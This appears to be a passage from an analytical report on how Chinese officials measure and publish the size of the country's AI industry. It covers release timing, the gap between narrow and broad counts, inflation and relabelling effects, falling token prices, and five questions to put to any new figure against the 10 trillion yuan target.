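The milestones also help identify which count an official is using. In 2027 the two paths are so far apart that a total of 6 trillion yuan could only be a broad count. By 2029 they are much closer, and a total of 7.5 trillion could be a narrow count that has grown quickly or a broad one that has grown slowly. The next two years are therefore the best time to find out what the NDRC includes in its count.

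### When the figures come out

The next table is based on when each body published its figures in 2026. Most of the dates reflect usual practice rather than a commitment to publish, and CCID may never repeat its estimate.

| Publisher | Figure | Usual time |
|---|---|---|
| National Bureau of Statistics | growth in the value added of electronics and chip factories | middle of the month |
| National Bureau of Statistics | industrial profits | around the 27th of the month |
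| MIIT | sales of electronics and software companies | around the end of the month |
| MIIT | size of the core AI industry | January to March, then at autumn conferences |
| CCID | size of the smart economy | April |
| CAICT | core AI industry by layer | August |
| NDRC | forecasts and remarks on AI-related industries | March congress, monthly press conferences |

The first total for 2026 should therefore appear by March 2027, and CAICT's breakdown around August. If the pattern holds, officials will not report on 2030 until early 2031.

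Two other MIIT projects, neither with a fixed date, could matter more than anything in the table. The ministry's chief engineer, Wang Weiming, said in July that it would issue five-year plans for individual industries and was preparing statistical surveys of important "future industries", according to 经济参考报's *上半年规模以上工业增加值同比增5.4%* (2026). A plan for AI could finally supply a list of industries and a base year for the target.

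### How 2026 is going

Wang Ruomeng's forecast of more than 30 per cent growth in 2026 is well below the 53 per cent that the narrow count requires. 人民網日本語版 describes the forecast as provisional, and "more than 30" could turn out to be 40. If growth is exactly 30 per cent, the core industry will end the year at 1.56 trillion yuan and will then have to grow by about 59 per cent in each of the next four years:

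(10 ÷ 1.56)^(1/4) − 1 ≈ 59 per cent

A second year of 30 per cent growth would raise the required rate for the last three years to 70 per cent.

The only estimate in yuan for part of 2026 comes from Yao Jia of MIIT's science and technology department. On 24 November, Yao said the core industry's total for the first half was expected to exceed 750 billion yuan, China.org.cn reported. To reach the NDRC's forecast of 1.56 trillion for the year, the industry would need 810 billion in the second half, 8 per cent more than in the first. To reach the first milestone of 1.83 trillion, it would need 1.08 trillion, or 44 per cent more. Yao's estimate is therefore consistent with the forecast, and the core industry will probably miss the milestone.

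Eight days later, Wei Wei, who runs the same department, returned to the 2025 total of 1.2 trillion yuan without saying which year it covered, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry tops 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026).

Officials reported growth of more than 30 per cent for the first half of 2026, but this does not confirm the full-year forecast. The figure measures value added in AI-related branches of manufacturing, according to CCTV News' *AI为经济增长不断“上分”* (2026), and the National Bureau of Statistics' *Industrial Production Operation in June 2026* (2026) notes that growth rates for value added exclude price changes.

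Reports soon omitted these details. According to CCTV News' *超30%增速 人工智能成为经济增长的澎湃动力源* (2026), the NDRC's spokesperson, Jiang Yi, said on 31 July that "related industries" had kept up growth of more than 30 per cent, but did not specify the measure. China Daily's *AI Trumpeted as Powerhouse of China's Economic Development* (2026) then reported this as "30-plus percent annual growth" for the country's AI industry. Jiang may have meant a different figure, but the period and the percentage are the same.

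The 30 per cent is not an average for high-tech manufacturing either. China Information News reported that value added in chip manufacturing rose by 67.3 per cent in the first half, but electronics as a whole grew by 14.8 per cent and digital products by 12.3 per cent. It also reported that growth in electronics increased to 19.1 per cent in July.

CCID has not published a total for 2026, but MIIT's sales data allow a rough check of the broad count. Electronics manufacturers' revenue rose by 18.5 per cent in the first half, according to 中国网's *上半年规上电子信息制造业营业收入9.41万亿元 同比增长18.5%* (2026). Revenue from IT services rose by 10.4 per cent, according to 每日经济新闻's *工信部：上半年集成电路设计收入2365亿元 同比增长20.1%* (2026). Suppose that the smart products in CCID's total grow at the first rate in 2026 and its technology services at the second. The new total would be:

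3.19 × 1.185 + 1.58 × 1.104 ≈ 5.52 trillion yuan

That almost exactly matches the milestone of 5.53 trillion. Smart products have probably grown faster than ordinary electronics, so the broad count may well be ahead of schedule. The check is crude because some smart products, such as cars, are not electronics, and the second half of the year may differ from the first.

### Passing 10 trillion with little change in the economy

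The easiest way to reach 10 trillion yuan would be to count more industries. Electronics manufacturers alone took in 9.41 trillion yuan in the first half of 2026, so adding a fifth of their annual revenue would raise any AI total by nearly 4 trillion. A wider definition usually causes a mismatch between the published totals and the published growth rate. For example, if officials reported 6 trillion yuan for 2028 and growth of 40 per cent, the 2027 total on the same definition would be about 4.3 trillion. If they had originally published 2.8 trillion for 2027, the difference of 1.5 trillion would be due to the wider definition.

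Shanghai's figures show how easily the baseline for a target can change. The city government put its AI industry above 550 billion yuan in 2025, but 沈 (2026), in *从破题到奔向万亿，上半年上海三大先导产业制造业产值同比增长14.5%*, gives more than 637 billion for the same year, counting only firms above the statistical size threshold. Leaving out small firms should have lowered the total, so either the definition changed or the first estimate was too low. Shanghai wants the industry to reach 1 trillion yuan during the current five-year plan. Reaching that in 2030 would take annual growth of 13 per cent from the lower figure but only 9 per cent from the higher one.

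Relabelling products would have a similar effect without any change to the list of industries. For example, if Chinese consumers bought 280 million phones in both 2026 and 2030, at 3,000 yuan each, and the share with AI features rose from 50 to 90 per cent, another 112 million phones a year would count as AI products. That would add 336 billion yuan, or 3.4 per cent of the target, with no increase in total phone sales. If sales of AI phones rise quickly while sales of all phones barely move, most of the growth is relabelling.

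Higher prices for chips and memory would also raise the total, and this may already be happening. China produced 23.1 per cent more integrated circuits in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. Over the same period, chip manufacturers' profits rose by 2,579.5 per cent and computer manufacturers' by 689.3 per cent, according to Xinhua's *Profits of China's electronics industry up 96.9 pct in H1* (2026).

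Profits can jump like this when they start from almost nothing and prices rise faster than costs. For example, a chip factory with sales of 100 million yuan and costs of 99 million makes a profit of 1 million. If it raises its prices by 26 per cent while its costs and the number of chips it sells stay the same, its profit rises to 27 million, an increase of 2,600 per cent.

Prices are probably only part of the explanation. The value added of chip factories grew much faster than the number of chips even after the statistics bureau removed price changes, so manufacturers probably moved towards more valuable chips as well. But the bureau said in July that demand for computing power was pushing up electronics prices, and mobile phones cost 4 per cent more in the first half than a year earlier, China Information News reported. If all prices in the broad count rose by 4 per cent a year until 2030,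 the industries would need real growth of about 11.5 per cent a year, instead of 16, to reach 10 trillion yuan.

Sales that grow faster than both units sold and real value added would be evidence of rising prices. Electronics revenue grew nearly 4 percentage points faster than real value added in the first half of 2026. This is consistent with rising prices but does not prove them, because revenue also grows faster than value added when factories buy more of their parts instead of making them.

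The reported total would jump most if officials switched from counting the core industry to counting related industries. At 30 per cent growth a year, the core industry would reach 3.4 trillion yuan in 2029. If officials then reported the size of the smart economy for 2030, and CCID's forecast proved correct, the total would be 12.6 trillion yuan, nearly four times the 2029 figure. Officials have probably made the switch if they stop citing MIIT's core figure in speeches and instead give a much larger number without a total for the year before.

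The separate 10 trillion yuan figure for the six emerging pillar industries could cause similar confusion. An announcement about "AI and emerging industries" might cite that figure, which would not show that AI-related industries had met their own target.

### When falling prices hide growing use

The opposite mistake is also possible, because AI companies can do far more work without earning much more. Suppose a hospital pays a company 10 yuan to analyse each scan. If the price falls to 2 yuan and the hospital sends four times as many scans, the company's revenue falls by 20 per cent.

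Token use in China is growing fast enough for price cuts of this kind to matter. It passed 140 trillion a day after rising a thousandfold in two years, according to a related headline in Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國人工智能相關行業保持30%以上高增長* (2026). That is an average increase of about 32-fold a year. CAICT estimates that revenue from models and frameworks rose only 2.9-fold in 2025. If token use grew at its average rate that year, revenue per token fell by about 91 per cent:

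1 − (2.9 ÷ 32) ≈ 0.91

This is only a rough indication, because free services account for many tokens and the revenue category includes other products.

Cloud services show a similar gap. National revenue from cloud computing and big data rose by 12.1 per cent in the first half of 2026, while intelligent computing power reached 2.8 times its level a year earlier. Much of that capacity may serve its owners' products and earn no rental income. The revenue category also includes ordinary storage and databases, which can hide rapid growth in AI. 沈 reports that revenue from cloud services for AI computing in Shanghai rose by 69.4 per cent in the first quarter, to about 24 billion yuan.

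Token counts, by contrast, can exaggerate how much useful work AI is doing. The Shanghai company Infinigence told 沈 that its token use had risen 40-fold since December 2025 and that AI agents accounted for the entire increase. An agent may reread its instructions, try several approaches and check its own results, so it can use many times more tokens on one job than a chatbot uses to answer a question.

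The adoption rate in key manufacturing scenarios is a useful third measure because cheaper tokens and longer chains of work do not directly affect it. If adoption and token use both keep rising while CAICT's figures for models and applications level off, the most likely explanation is falling prices. China could then miss the 10 trillion yuan target even though factories and households were getting more out of AI than planners had expected.

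### Five questions for any new figure

1. **Which industries does it cover?** Look for the words "core", "related" or "smart economy", and then for a list of industries, because officials have used "related" in more than one sense.

2. **Is it sales or value added?** "Industry scale" normally means sales. Only value added belongs in a comparison with GDP.

3. **Which period does it cover?** The date of a speech is not enough, as Wei's remarks in December showed. A half-year total also needs a second half before it can go next to a yearly milestone.

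4. **Is the growth real or nominal?** Real growth excludes price changes, while the target is an amount in current yuan. The bureau's rates for value added are real, and MIIT's rates for company revenue are nominal.

5. **Did the publisher revise earlier years?** The National Bureau of Statistics' *Profits of Industrial Enterprises above the Designated Size* (2026) gives profits of 3,948 billion yuan for the first half of 2026, up 18.7 per cent "on a comparable basis". That implies profits of about 3,326 billion a year earlier, which need not match the figure the bureau published at the time. An AI total needs the same treatment: use the publisher's latest figure for the previous year, and ask for the reason if it has changed.
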